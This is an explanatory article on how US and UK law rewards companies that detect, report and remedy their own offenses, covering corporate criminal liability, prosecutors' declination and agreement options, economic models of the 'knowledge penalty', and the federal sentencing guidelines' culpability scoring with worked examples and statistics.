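# Sentencing credit and declined prosecution for companies that detect and report their own offenses

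## What are these rewards, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Companies in the United States and the United Kingdom can reduce their punishment for a crime by finding it themselves, reporting it to prosecutors and repairing the damage. Depending on the program, the reward is a lower fine, an agreement that spares the company a conviction, or a declination, which is a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges. Governments offer these rewards because most of the evidence of corporate crime is inside companies, in ledgers, emails, test results and the memories of staff, and outside investigators miss much of it.

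The law can leave a company that searches its own operations for wrongdoing and finds some in a worse legal position than a company that never searched. This added legal risk is the knowledge penalty. A reward smaller than this penalty gives a company little reason to look.

### How a company becomes guilty

A company can act only through people, so the law needs a rule for when a person's crime is also the company's. US federal courts use *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), a doctrine from civil damages law. Under the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, a chapter of the federal prosecutors' manual, the government must show that an employee or other agent acted within the scope of their duties and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company.

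The founding case is the Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). Federal law at the time required railroads to publish their rates and charge every shipper the same. New York Central charged the published rate of 23 cents per 100 pounds to carry sugar from New York to Detroit, then refunded five cents of it, partly to keep the buyer from shipping by water. A jury convicted both the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy. The court fined Pomeroy $1,000 and the railroad $18,000 on each of six counts, bringing the railroad's total to $108,000.

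The railroad objected that neither its directors nor its shareholders had authorized a crime, and that the fine would fall on innocent shareholders. The Court replied that the laws against rebates had proved unenforceable when only individuals faced punishment. It saw no good reason not to charge corporations with "the knowledge and purposes of their agents" for crimes that consist of purposely doing what a statute forbids. The company is therefore responsible for what the employee knew as well as what the employee did.

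Later courts read the test broadly. In 1985 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Automated Medical Laboratories for the acts of a subsidiary's employee. The company argued that he was only serving his own ambition, but the court reasoned that his advancement depended on the company's well-being, so he was acting partly for its benefit. A company can be liable even if it didn't profit. A compliance program, meaning the rules, training and audits intended to keep staff within the law, is no defense either. The Department of Justice notes that courts have upheld corporate liability for acts that company policy or express instructions had forbidden.

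A US company can be criminally liable for a bribe that one salesperson pays to win it a contract, even if the company has good rules and enforces them honestly. Its good conduct counts later, when a prosecutor decides what to charge or a judge sets the fine, and the rewards for self-reporting apply then.

### What a prosecutor can do

A federal prosecutor with a provable case against a company has four broad choices.

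| Outcome | Charge in court | Conviction | What the company usually owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declination | None | No | Under current policy, its profits from the offense and compensation for victims |
| Non-prosecution agreement (NPA) | None, if the company keeps its promises for a set term | No | A penalty, cooperation and compliance reforms |
| Deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) | Prosecutors file a charge, suspend it, and drop it if the company keeps its promises | No, if it keeps them | Much the same as under an NPA |
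| Guilty plea or trial | Prosecutors file a charge and pursue it | Yes, if the company pleads guilty or loses | A fine and restitution, often with probation |

Prosecutors choose among these by weighing eleven factors, which the department calls illustrative. They include the seriousness of the offense, how far it spread through the company, and the company's past record, cooperation, steps to fix the problem and compliance program quality. Voluntary self-disclosure is a separate factor. A report qualifies only if the company makes it promptly, before discovery is imminent, and is not already required to make it by a regulation, a contract or an earlier settlement.

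Another factor is the harm a conviction would do to people who had no part in the crime. A convicted company can lose eligibility for government contracts or federally funded health programs, which may hurt its employees, pensioners and customers. For this reason, the Department of Justice defends NPAs and DPAs as a middle ground. An outright declination may let a corporate offender escape consequences, and a conviction may ruin bystanders, whereas an agreement can require payment and reform while preserving the threat of prosecution. None of the four outcomes normally protects the individuals involved, whom prosecutors assess separately.

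For most of the history of corporate prosecution, a company that reported its own offense could only hope for leniency. The Department of Justice now commits in advance to not prosecuting under certain conditions. According to its *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, a summary last updated in July 2026, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily disclosed the offense, fully cooperated and promptly fixed the problems, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the offense, a payment called disgorgement.

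### The knowledge penalty

The penalty comes from the mental element of many offenses, the records that a search creates, and the duties that begin when a company learns of a problem.

Many crimes require proof that the defendant knew a fact or recklessly ignored a risk. Punitive damages, which civil juries award to punish rather than compensate, generally require a similar state of mind, such as conscious disregard of a danger. An internal test or audit can supply this missing element. Since *New York Central*, the knowledge of the employee who ran the test can count as the company's own.

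How much an audit adds to a company's legal exposure depends partly on an unsettled point of law. In a large company, employees in several departments may each know some of the incriminating facts while no one knows them all. Open Casebook, a platform for free law textbooks, reports that courts in civil enforcement cases have disagreed on whether this "collective knowledge" is enough to show that the company knew, or whether one agent or group must have had all of it. If collective knowledge is enough, an audit changes little, because the company already knew in the legal sense. Otherwise, an auditor who brings the facts together creates the knowledge that a plaintiff or prosecutor needs.

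Records are the most practical of the three worries. Looking for a problem produces test logs, spreadsheets, interview notes and candid emails from engineers. In a civil suit the other side can demand relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery, and in a criminal investigation a grand jury can subpoena them. Attorney-client privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. The Department of Justice makes the same distinction for companies that want credit for cooperating. Prosecutors may not demand a lawyer's legal theories or protected interview memoranda, but the company must hand over the relevant facts, including those its lawyers learned in the interviews, along with business records and emails between non-lawyer employees.

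Becoming aware of a problem can also start a deadline for reporting it. Under the US Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer must report to the federal safety regulator within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect which could create a substantial hazard. The reward programs have their own time limit, which has stayed essentially constant since 2016, according to *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026), an article by lawyers at the firm White & Case. A company must disclose an offense within a reasonably prompt time after becoming aware of it, and must prove that it did so. The chemical company Albemarle reported about nine months after it obtained evidence of misconduct, and prosecutors ruled that this was too late.

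The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), the chapter of the federal guidelines that judges consult when they fine companies, recommends a higher fine if senior managers condoned the crime. A person has "condoned" an offense if they knew of it and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or end it.

Two imaginary firms, Alder and Birch, show how these effects combine. They sell the same electric heater, which has a cord that sometimes overheats, and each firm has 100,000 in people's homes. Alder runs a long-duration test and its engineers write up the fault, while Birch never runs the test. Over the next month, each firm's heaters start the same number of fires.

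Both firms will probably have to compensate the victims, since American product liability law generally makes the seller of a defective product pay whether or not it knew of the defect. But Alder also had a day to notify the regulator, and if its managers spent two weeks arguing over the results, the delay may be a violation. The victims' lawyers can obtain the engineers' report, read it to a jury and ask for punitive damages on the ground that Alder knew. If a prosecutor considers charging Alder with an offense that requires knowledge, the report is evidence of that knowledge. Birch has no report, its one-day deadline may not have started, and its lawyers can truthfully say that nobody at the firm knew.

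Alder still had reasons to test. It can warn its customers and recall the heaters, which means fewer fires and fewer plaintiffs, and a jury may think well of a firm that moved quickly. Birch may also be liable, because failing to test can itself be negligent. The penalty matters most when the harm has already happened or the repair is slow, costly or incomplete, because knowledge then brings legal risk and saves the company little. For the public, Alder's choice is the better one, since only Alder is in a position to stop the fires.

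The doctrine of willful blindness partly limits a company's ability to avoid liability by choosing not to know. Under it, a court treats a defendant as knowing a fact if the defendant believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The Supreme Court stated that standard in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), and the opinion on FindLaw shows that the justices meant it to be narrower than recklessness or negligence. The doctrine doesn't cover Birch, which never suspected its cord. It may also not cover a firm that has a vague worry and leaves the test out of next year's budget, because it requires both a belief in a high probability and deliberate action.

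Sentencing judges apply a looser standard. The U.S. Sentencing Commission considers a person "willfully ignorant" if they did not investigate despite circumstances that would have led a reasonable person to do so. But this standard affects only the size of the fine, and only after a conviction. A company that avoids ever becoming suspicious faces little risk under either rule.

### Looking and reporting

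A company first decides whether to look for offenses and hazards through audits, monitoring or tests (self-detection). If it finds something, it then decides whether to tell the authorities. Different people often make the two decisions, and a policy can improve one without changing the other.

Many companies that find misconduct don't report it. Andrews and colleagues describe the alternative to disclosure as investigating the misconduct, fixing it, and waiting to see whether the Justice Department inquires. They write as defense lawyers and don't say how many clients choose this, but they give specific reasons for it. The government may never find out. Cooperating with an investigation of unknown length means legal fees and lost management time. Even a declination becomes public, and civil suits may follow. Waiting is also less risky because a company that prosecutors do catch can still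 earn a meaningful discount by cooperating fully at that point. Andrews and colleagues advise companies that stay silent to investigate thoroughly and repair the damage anyway.

Companies can be rewarded for looking for offenses or for reporting them. The sentencing guidelines list two factors that reduce a company's punishment. The first, an effective compliance and ethics program, rewards looking. The second, self-reporting, cooperation or acceptance of responsibility, rewards what the company does once it knows of an offense. A promise to decline prosecution also rewards reporting, because a company that has found nothing has nothing to disclose. It can encourage looking only indirectly, if the company expects before ordering an audit that finding and reporting an offense will leave it better off than never knowing, or at least that the option to report will be worth something if the audit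 finds one. Economists have modeled this choice formally. A generous reward for reporting may draw confessions from companies that stumbled on a problem but not lead other companies to search.

These rewards were introduced separately over nearly five decades. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division began a leniency program for price-fixers and other cartel members in 1978 and substantially rewrote it in 1993. The federal sentencing guidelines for organizations took effect on November 1, 1991. British prosecutors have been able to offer deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) since 2014. In April 2016, the Justice Department's Criminal Division opened a pilot program for companies that disclosed foreign bribery, which led to its present Corporate Enforcement Policy (CEP). On March 10, 2026, the department issued a single version of that policy for all federal corporate crime except antitrust.

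## When does it pay a company to look for its own offenses and report them?

Economists and legal scholars worked out much of the theory behind these rewards between 1992 and 2000. They assumed that a company compares the average cost of each choice, counting a 10% chance of paying $100 million as $10 million. Under this assumption, a company that already knows of an offense reports it if reporting costs less on average than staying silent. The decision to look for offenses in the first place depends on a different comparison.

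### Reporting a known offense

The basic model comes from Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Each person chooses whether to commit an act that harms others and brings the offender a benefit, which varies from person to person. Inspectors examine a fraction *p* of the population, and any offender they catch pays a penalty *s*. People consider only the expected penalty, *p* × *s*, so they commit the act if the benefit is at least that large.

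Kaplow and Shavell then let offenders come forward and pay a smaller but certain amount, *r*. An offender accepts the offer if

*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

If inspectors catch one offender in ten and the penalty is $100 million, an offender will report only if doing so reduces the penalty to $10 million or less. The discount has to be very large when detection is unlikely, because it must be at least *s* × (1 − *p*), where *s* is the full penalty and *p* is the chance of getting caught. In this case that is $90 million, or 90% of the penalty. A program that halves the penalty therefore appeals only to offenders who think they have at least an even chance of getting caught.

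Self-reporting saves the government the cost of examining people who confess. It also replaces an uncertain penalty with a fixed one, which benefits anyone who dislikes risk. But it adds administrative costs because the government must collect from everyone who confesses, not only from those it would have caught. Under Kaplow and Shavell's formula, if inspectors catch one offender in ten, the government saves money only if examining a suspect costs more than nine times as much as collecting a payment.

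The right discount also depends on when the offender confesses. When the police know that a crime has occurred but not who did it, an early confession saves them most of an investigation and deserves a large reduction. The reduction should be small if they have already gathered substantial evidence. The Justice Department's requirement that a company report before discovery is imminent follows the same logic.

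Kaplow and Shavell thought that the discounts offered in 1994 were often too small to encourage as much reporting as discounts could. They also gave reasons why an offender might stay silent even under a better scheme. Some offenders underestimate the penalty or the chance of being caught, and some know that they are unusually unlikely to be caught. Others don't know that they have broken the law, such as a firm that doesn't realize a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance.

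### Deciding whether to look

Ordinary liability can give a company good reason to check for risks. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, studied firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their activities are and how well precautions work. In his model, strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, leads the firm to investigate as much as is best for society. This result assumes that learning about a risk does not make a lawsuit or a fine more likely.

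Suppose a firm must pay for all the harm its product does, whether or not it tests for defects. The product has a one-in-five chance of containing a defect that would do $50 million of harm. Testing for the defect costs $1 million, and fixing it costs $5 million. If the firm doesn't test, it expects to pay $10 million. If it does, it expects to pay $2 million, with $1 million going to the test and an average of $1 million to repairs. Testing saves the firm and the public the same $8 million because the firm pays for all the harm.

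The result fails once a search makes detection more likely. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) describes a real case. The Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that beer spilled during production was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed the findings, and the state's health department, which would never have known of the violations without the review, then sought more than $1 million in fines.

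In Pfaff and Sanchirico's model, a firm must investigate before it can know how much environmental harm it is causing or correct it. An investigation reveals everything to the firm, but it also raises the chance that the regulator will find out. The regulator wants firms to investigate when that is worthwhile, and then to fix any problem that costs less to fix than the harm it does. They show that a single fine for each level of harm can't achieve both.

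Suppose a leak does $10 million of harm, and the regulator catches 20% of the firms that have investigated but only 10% of those that have not. The fine must be $50 million for a firm that has found the leak to expect to pay the full $10 million. A firm that never investigated has only a 10% chance of paying the same fine, so it expects to pay $5 million.

If the repair costs $7 million, society would gain $3 million from finding and fixing the leak. But the firm would spend $7 million to avoid an expected fine of $5 million, so it prefers not to know. If the repair costs $15 million, it would cost society more than it saves, and looking for the leak doubles the firm's expected fine and gains the firm nothing. In both cases the firm investigates too little. Public debate had concentrated on the added risk of fines for problems a firm finds but doesn't fix. Pfaff and Sanchirico point out that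 firms also undervalue finding the problems they would fix.

A negligence rule, which would fine firms only for leaks that were worth fixing, solves part of this problem. The firm with the $15 million repair is no longer penalized for investigating, but the firm with the $7 million repair still expects to pay only $5 million if it stays ignorant, so it has no reason to investigate.

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, analyzed a company that is liable for its employees' crimes and must decide how closely to monitor them. Monitoring deters some crimes but exposes a larger share of those that still occur, and the company is fined for the ones exposed. For example, a firm's staff might pay ten bribes a year. If the authorities discover one in ten and fine the firm $10 million for each discovery, its expected fines are $10 million a year. If monitoring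 cuts the number of bribes to six but the authorities then discover three in ten, expected fines rise to $18 million, even though staff commit 40% fewer crimes. Doubling the fine would make monitoring even less attractive, because it would then add $16 million to expected fines instead of $8 million.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, used this point to separate two kinds of effort by companies. Strict liability encourages preventive measures, such as screening new staff or tightening financial controls, which make crimes harder or less profitable to commit without changing the chance that the authorities will punish the company for any crimes that still occur. It can discourage policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, which raise that chance.

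They also found that employees may not believe a company's threat to expose them, because they can work out that investigating and reporting a crime after it happens can only cost the company money. Strict liability doesn't solve this problem, since it gives the company no reason to carry out the threat. A rule that rewards the company for investigating and reporting makes the threat believable and may prevent some of the crimes.

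### The two conditions and a worked example

A company's position can be written with a few more symbols. Let *p*₀ be the chance of detection for a company that is unaware of an offense, and *s*₀ the total it would then pay in fines and damages. Let *p*₁ and *s*₁ be the same quantities for a company that knows and stays silent. The price of reporting, *r*, now includes every cost that follows from a report. A company that knows of an offense reports it if

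*r* ≤ *p*₁ × *s*₁

A search costs *i* and has a probability *q* of finding an offense. The company searches only if

*i* + *q* × (the smaller of *r* and *p*₁ × *s*₁) < *q* × *p*₀ × *s*₀

The left side is the cost of the search plus the cost of the company's best response to what it finds. The right side is what the company expects to pay if it never knows. If the search is free, *q* drops out, and the company searches only if its best response to a discovery costs less than not knowing about the offense.

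The following figures are illustrative and ignore the cost of the search.

| The company's position | Chance of paying | Amount | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the offense | 10% | $140 million in fines and damages | $14 million |
| Aware and silent | 15% | $190 million in fines and damages | $28.5 million |
| Aware and reporting | Certain | $25 million ($10 million disgorgement, $5 million investigation, $10 million follow-on claims) | $25 million |

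The second row is higher than the first on both counts because the search leaves records and the company's silence counts against it.

A company that discovers the offense will report it, because reporting costs $25 million and staying silent costs $28.5 million. But its expected cost before the discovery was $14 million, so finding the offense left it $11 million worse off. Without the option to report, this knowledge penalty would have been $14.5 million, so the reward removes about a quarter of it. If the company's lawyers do this calculation before commissioning an audit, they will advise against one.

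At any reporting price between $14 million and $28.5 million, the company also confesses to offenses it finds by chance but avoids searching for others. A prosecutor who counted only confessions would miss the lack of searching and think the program was working well.

### Three ways to make looking pay

The most direct remedy is to make reporting cheaper. In the example, the cost would have to fall below $14 million. Prosecutors would find this hard to do alone, because the $25 million cost includes no fine and they have already given up everything they normally can, apart from the disgorgement. Letting the company keep its $10 million profit would leave it with the proceeds of a crime, and reporting would still cost $15 million. Barring all follow-on claims instead would also reduce the cost only to $15 million, and would leave victims without compensation. Follow-on costs vary widely in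 real cases, but in this example they affect the cost of reporting as much as anything the prosecutor controls.

A penalty for not looking raises the expected cost of staying unaware. The company in the example would search if that cost exceeded $25 million. At a 10% chance of detection, the bill for an offender that had not searched would have to exceed $250 million if caught, compared with $140 million now. More detection would also raise the expected cost. If the authorities caught 18% of unaware offenders instead of 10%, it would be $25.2 million, and the company would search with no change in penalties.

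Pfaff and Sanchirico recommend a version of this penalty as their ideal solution. In the leak example, the regulator would keep the $50 million fine for firms that had investigated and charge $100 million to those that had not. Both kinds of firm would then expect to pay $10 million in fines for an unrepaired leak. The firm with the $7 million repair would gain $3 million by finding and fixing the leak, the same amount that society would gain. The firm with the $15 million repair would lose nothing by investigating. A firm that investigated would avoid the higher fine even if it neither disclosed nor repaired what it found.

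The weakness of this solution is that a regulator often can't tell which companies have looked for violations, because a company can commission an audit designed to find nothing. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore suggest basing the fine on observable facts: how the regulator detected the violation, whether the firm disclosed it, and whether the firm took corrective action. A firm that disclosed or repaired a hidden problem must have found it first. The penalty is also limited, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

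Arlen and Kraakman reach a similar design by starting from the problem of monitoring employees. They favor a "composite regime" that sets a high penalty for every offense and reduces it for companies that carried out specified duties to monitor, investigate and report. The 1991 sentencing guidelines have this general structure, but Arlen and Kraakman conclude that the guidelines fail to give companies proper incentives to police themselves. They conclude the same about the laws, then in force in at least 18 states, that kept environmental audit reports out of evidence.

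The third remedy is to reward systematic searching, as the Environmental Protection Agency's 1995 Audit Policy does. If a company finds a violation through a systematic auditing program, the agency waives the entire part of the fine that reflects the violation's gravity. If the company finds it some other way, the agency reduces that part by 75%, so the reward for searching systematically is the remaining 25%. In both cases, the company must disclose the violation within 10 days of discovering it, correct it within 60 days and meet several other conditions. Violations that caused or may cause serious harm don't qualify. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) examined the policy's record in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* and questioned the agency's claim that the policy had succeeded.

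If the fine is already zero, this kind of reward has the same limit as cheaper reporting. The authorities could get around it by giving companies that search a discount on the offenses their audits miss. Suppose the company in the example runs an audit with an even chance of finding the offense. If the audit succeeds, the company reports and pays $25 million. If it fails, the company stays unaware and its expected bill is $14 million. The average is $19.5 million, so the company still prefers not to search. To bring the average below $14 million, the authorities would have to cut the total bill for a missed offense from $140 million to less than $30 million. Much of that bill may be civil damages, which prosecutors can't reduce.

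Arlen and Kraakman reject another option, which is for the government to pay companies to search for offenses or report them. Payments for good enforcement would have to be funded by taxes and go to every firm, including those where nothing went wrong. The payments could also keep firms in business when their activities create too much risk. A company might even encourage its employees to commit offenses so that it could profit from both the crime and the report.

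### The value of stopping harm early

The example so far describes an offense that is over. If the offense is still going on, the company can limit its losses by finding it. Kaplow and Shavell briefly note this benefit, saying that early notice of a toxic spill can make it easier to contain.

In the second condition, the saving goes on the right-hand side. If *b* is what the company expects to save by ending the offense now, it searches if

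*i* + *q* × (the smaller of *r* and *p*₁ × *s*₁) < *q* × (*p*₀ × *s*₀ + *b*)

With the figures above, *b* must exceed $11 million for a search to pay, even if the search itself costs nothing. Suppose a bribery scheme adds $4 million to the company's expected fines and damages each year. An audit pays if it ends the scheme three years early, which saves $12 million, but not if it ends the scheme only two years early, which saves $8 million.

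This favors searches for continuing hazards, such as a leaking tank or a defective product still on sale, over searches through old transactions. But the company counts only the harm it expects to pay for. If the leak poisons people who never trace their illness to the factory, stopping it helps them greatly but adds nothing to *b*. The companies least likely to be caught therefore have the least reason to look, even when the harm is severe.

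### Does leniency weaken deterrence?

Every discount makes an offense cheaper for the company that commits it. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) find that when deterrence is already weak and harmful misconduct is profitable, discounts for companies that report themselves or adopt compliance programs can increase the total harm by making misconduct even more profitable. Managers' pay often adds to the problem by undermining penalties aimed at the company and its managers.

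Kaplow and Shavell's reply to the general worry is that a discount need not change the expected penalty for an offense. If the government sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, an offender that reports itself pays a certain $10 million instead of facing a 10% chance of paying $100 million. The same offenders will still commit the offense, but the government saves the cost of catching those who confess.

Whether it pays a company to look for its own offenses and report them depends on the government keeping up its inspections, because the threat of detection makes the reduced penalty acceptable. It also depends on matching the reduction to the chance of detection. A standard reduction is too large for a company that was about to be caught and too small for one whose offense was well hidden.

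A discount large enough to encourage searching is harder to defend. In the worked example, a company that knows about its offense expects to pay $28.5 million if it stays silent, so a reporting price of $28.5 million would leave deterrence unchanged. The actual price of $25 million is slightly too low. To make searching worthwhile, the price has to fall below $14 million. That weakens deterrence little where the company would have been unaware of the offense, since it expected to pay only $14 million anyway. But if its managers planned the offense, they can now expect the company to pay less than half the $28.5 million it faced before. They can commit the crime and confess if the risk of being caught grows. This is a strong reason to keep the largest discounts for offenses in which senior managers took no part.

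Leniency toward a company can also help deter its employees from offending. As Arlen and Kraakman argue, when a company reports an offense, the people who committed it are more likely to be prosecuted. A salesperson who expects the company to report a bribe has more to fear than one who expects it to keep quiet, even if the company itself pays less.

Arlen and Kraakman still want companies to pay a substantial penalty after doing everything the law requires. They set this residual penalty at the harm divided by the probability of detection. For an offense that does $20 million of harm and is detected one time in four, it is $80 million. On average the company then pays for all the harm its business causes, which gives it a reason to prevent offenses and to stay out of activities that do more harm than they are worth. To reward policing, they set an even higher penalty for companies that neglected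 their duties.

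## How do the US Sentencing Guidelines cut a company's fine, and how often do they?

Under Chapter Eight of the federal sentencing guidelines, a judge sentencing a convicted company works out a base fine from the seriousness of the offense. The judge then scores the company's culpability and uses the score to choose a multiplier that raises or lowers the base fine.

### From the base fine to the fine range

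The base fine is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table, the company's pre-tax gain from the offense, and the loss it caused. The table figure depends on the offense level, a number the guidelines assign to each crime based on its type and seriousness. In the U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2025 manual, the table runs from $8,500 at level 6 or below to $150 million at level 38 or above.

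Loss counts only to the extent that the company caused it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, so the knowledge penalty can apply at this first step. Suppose a firm earns $2 million by selling parts with false safety certificates, and the parts then cause $30 million of damage. The $30 million can serve as the base fine if an internal test revealed the danger and the firm sold the parts anyway, but not if nobody at the firm knew of the danger or recklessly ignored it. Unintended harm can still affect the fine, because the offense level for fraud also rises with the loss.

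A table with higher fines is due to take effect on November 1, 2026, unless Congress intervenes. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026), a dollar in 2014, the base year for the last adjustment, was worth $1.36 in 2025 money. After rounding, the entries rise by between 18% and 50%, and the top one goes from $150 million to $200 million. The old table will still apply to offenses committed from November 2015 through October 2026. The change doesn't affect the base fine when it is set by gain or loss.

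Every company starts with a culpability score of 5. The involvement of senior people adds the most points. A company with at least 200 employees gains 3 points if a top executive took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it, or if managers with substantial authority widely tolerated it. The addition rises to 4 points at 1,000 employees and 5 at 5,000. In smaller firms, one manager's involvement adds 2 points if the firm has at least 50 employees and 1 if it has at least 10. Obstructing justice adds 3 points, and similar past misconduct or breaching a court order can add 1 or 2.

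The score determines a minimum and a maximum multiplier. At 5 points, the multipliers are 1 and 2. Between 1 and 10 points, each additional point adds 0.2 to the minimum and 0.4 to the maximum, so the multipliers are 2 and 4 at 10 points or more. At 0 or below, they are 0.05 and 0.20.

Multiplying the base fine by these two numbers gives the range. The judge chooses a fine within it, then adds any gain the company has not paid and will not pay out in restitution or other remedies, so a low score doesn't let a company keep its profit. The judge generally should not choose a lower fine within the range because of the cost of compensating victims, but may do so because of punitive sanctions imposed elsewhere.

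These rules don't cover environmental offenses, most food and drug offenses, or import and export offenses. Judges set fines for those under the general sentencing statutes. For offenses the rules do cover, the guideline range also matters outside court, because the Justice Department's Corporate Enforcement Policy expresses its discounts as percentages off the guideline fine.

### Credit for a compliance program

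A company subtracts 3 points if it had an effective compliance and ethics program when the offense occurred. Section 8B2.1 of the guidelines sets seven minimum requirements:

1. The company has standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime.
2. The board understands and oversees the program, a senior executive has overall responsibility for it, and the people who run it day to day have adequate resources, authority and direct access to the board.
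3. The company makes reasonable efforts to keep people with a known or discoverable history of illegal conduct out of positions of substantial authority.
4. It trains its directors, managers and employees, and its outside agents where appropriate.
5. It monitors and audits its operations to detect crime, evaluates the program periodically, and gives staff a way to report suspicions without fear of retaliation.
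6. It enforces the program consistently, through incentives and through discipline for those who offend or fail to take reasonable steps to stop others.
7. After detecting a crime, it responds appropriately and acts to prevent a repeat.

The company must also periodically assess which crimes are most likely to occur in its business, and focus its compliance efforts on those. For example, a firm whose sales staff can set prices needs controls against price-fixing. Small firms can meet the requirements informally, for instance by training employees in staff meetings. Ignoring accepted industry practice counts against a firm of any size.

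A program can qualify even if it failed to prevent or detect the offense. The 3 points therefore reduce the fine for offenses that a company's audits miss, which is one of the remedies for companies that search too little. Suppose a junior employee commits an offense with a base fine of $10 million, and the company learns of it only when investigators arrive, then cooperates and accepts responsibility. Without a program, the company has a score of 3 and faces a fine of $6 million to $12 million. An effective program lowers the score to 0 and the fine to between $0.5 million and $2 million.

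### Credit for reporting and cooperating

The guidelines offer three reductions for a company's conduct after the offense, and a company receives only the largest for which it qualifies.

| Reduction | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 5 points | Report the offense to the authorities, cooperate fully and clearly accept responsibility |
| 2 points | Cooperate fully and clearly accept responsibility |
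| 1 point | Clearly accept responsibility |

To earn 5 points, the company must report within a reasonably prompt time after learning of the offense, and before disclosure or a government investigation is imminent. The company must make the report itself, so it gets no credit when an employee goes to the authorities independently.

A company must begin cooperating at essentially the same time as it is officially notified of a criminal investigation. The main test of thoroughness is whether it has disclosed enough for investigators to establish the nature and extent of the offense and identify the individuals responsible. The company can still receive full credit for its own efforts if some employees refuse to talk. Pleading guilty before trial and truthfully admitting the conduct is ordinarily strong evidence that a company has accepted responsibility.

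### When a company loses the program credit

A company loses the 3 points if it learns of an offense and unreasonably delays reporting it. The guidelines allow reasonable time for an internal investigation and require no report if the company reasonably concluded that no offense had occurred.

Under this rule, companies with good programs lose more credit by not reporting. If such a company finds an offense, says nothing, and cooperates once the authorities discover it, it earns 2 points for cooperation and none for the program. If it had reported promptly, it would have earned 5 points and kept the 3 for the program. Staying silent therefore loses it 6 points, compared with 3 for a company with no program.

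A company with at least 200 employees also generally can't receive the credit if a top executive took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. The same applies if the person led a business unit with at least 200 employees or was responsible for the compliance program. If the person was a less senior manager with substantial authority, or a top executive of a firm with fewer than 200 employees, the judge presumes that the program was ineffective, but the company may try to prove otherwise.

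Since November 2010, a company has been able to escape both the bar and the presumption by meeting four conditions:

- The people who run the program report directly to the board or one of its committees.
- The program detected the offense before anyone outside the company discovered it or was reasonably likely to.
- The company promptly reported the offense to the authorities.
- Nobody with operational responsibility for the program took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it.

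The exception requires that the company's program detect the executive's crime and that the company report it, so a company whose program missed the crime can't use the exception, however good the program was.

### A worked example

A manufacturer with 600 employees saves $10 million by skipping tests that a government contract required and certifying that it performed them. Its head of sales knows about it. The savings count as gain, so the base fine is $10 million if neither the loss nor the table amount is higher. The company starts at 5 points, and the executive's involvement adds 3, for a score of 8.

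The last column of the table adds the $10 million gain, which the company must give up through restitution, other remedies or an addition to its fine.

| What the company does | Score | Multipliers | Fine range | Fine plus gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that earns credit | 8 | 1.60 to 3.20 | $16m to $32m | $26m to $42m |
| Cooperates and accepts responsibility | 6 | 1.20 to 2.40 | $12m to $24m | $22m to $34m |
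| Self-reports as well | 3 | 0.60 to 1.20 | $6m to $12m | $16m to $22m |
| Also had an effective program | 0 | 0.05 to 0.20 | $0.5m to $2m | $10.5m to $12m |

The score and multipliers in each row match the manual, but the company may not qualify for the bottom row. The head of a major function such as sales counts as a top executive, so the sales head's involvement, which raised the score to 8, also bars the program credit unless the company meets all four conditions of the 2010 exception. If the company reports in time but misses another condition, the lowest available range is $6 million to $12 million. If a customer exposes the false certificates before the company reports them, the company also loses the self-reporting credit, and the lowest range rises to $12 million to $24 million.

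Self-reporting halves the fine compared with cooperation alone, but it reduces the total payment by only 27% to 35% because the company must also give up its gain.

### How often courts give the credits

Grilli, Maass and Ray (2022), in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, reviewed the first three decades of corporate sentencing for the US Sentencing Commission. Federal courts sentenced 4,946 organizations between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, and 11 received credit for an effective compliance program. That is about 0.5% of the 2,421 organizations to which courts applied the fine rules, which is a better basis for comparison than the full total.

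The 5-point reduction for self-reporting was almost as rare. About 1.5% of organizations sentenced under the fine rules received it, or roughly 35 in thirty years. 54.6% received 2 points for cooperating and accepting responsibility, and 28.9% received 1 point for accepting responsibility alone.

None of the 11 organizations that got credit for a compliance program had reported itself, although nine cooperated. Seven had received extra points because people in authority took part in the offense or tolerated it, so that doesn't always rule out the credit. The 2010 exception apparently didn't apply in any of the 11 cases, because it requires a prompt report.

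The pattern continued in fiscal 2025, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* shows. Courts sentenced 110 organizations that year, and the commission recorded the use of the fine rules for 36. Of those 36, one had an effective compliance program and none had reported its offense. Fifteen received credit for cooperation and 14 for acceptance of responsibility alone. Two-thirds received extra culpability points for involvement in or tolerance of the crime.

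These figures don't show how many companies have good programs or report their crimes, because they include only convicted companies. A company whose self-report succeeds receives a declination or an agreement that avoids conviction, so it never enters the data. The sentencing records would show two self-reports whether 100 companies reported offenses and two were convicted, or only two reported and both were convicted. Grilli and colleagues think it fair to infer that the authorities use other remedies against organizations with effective programs.

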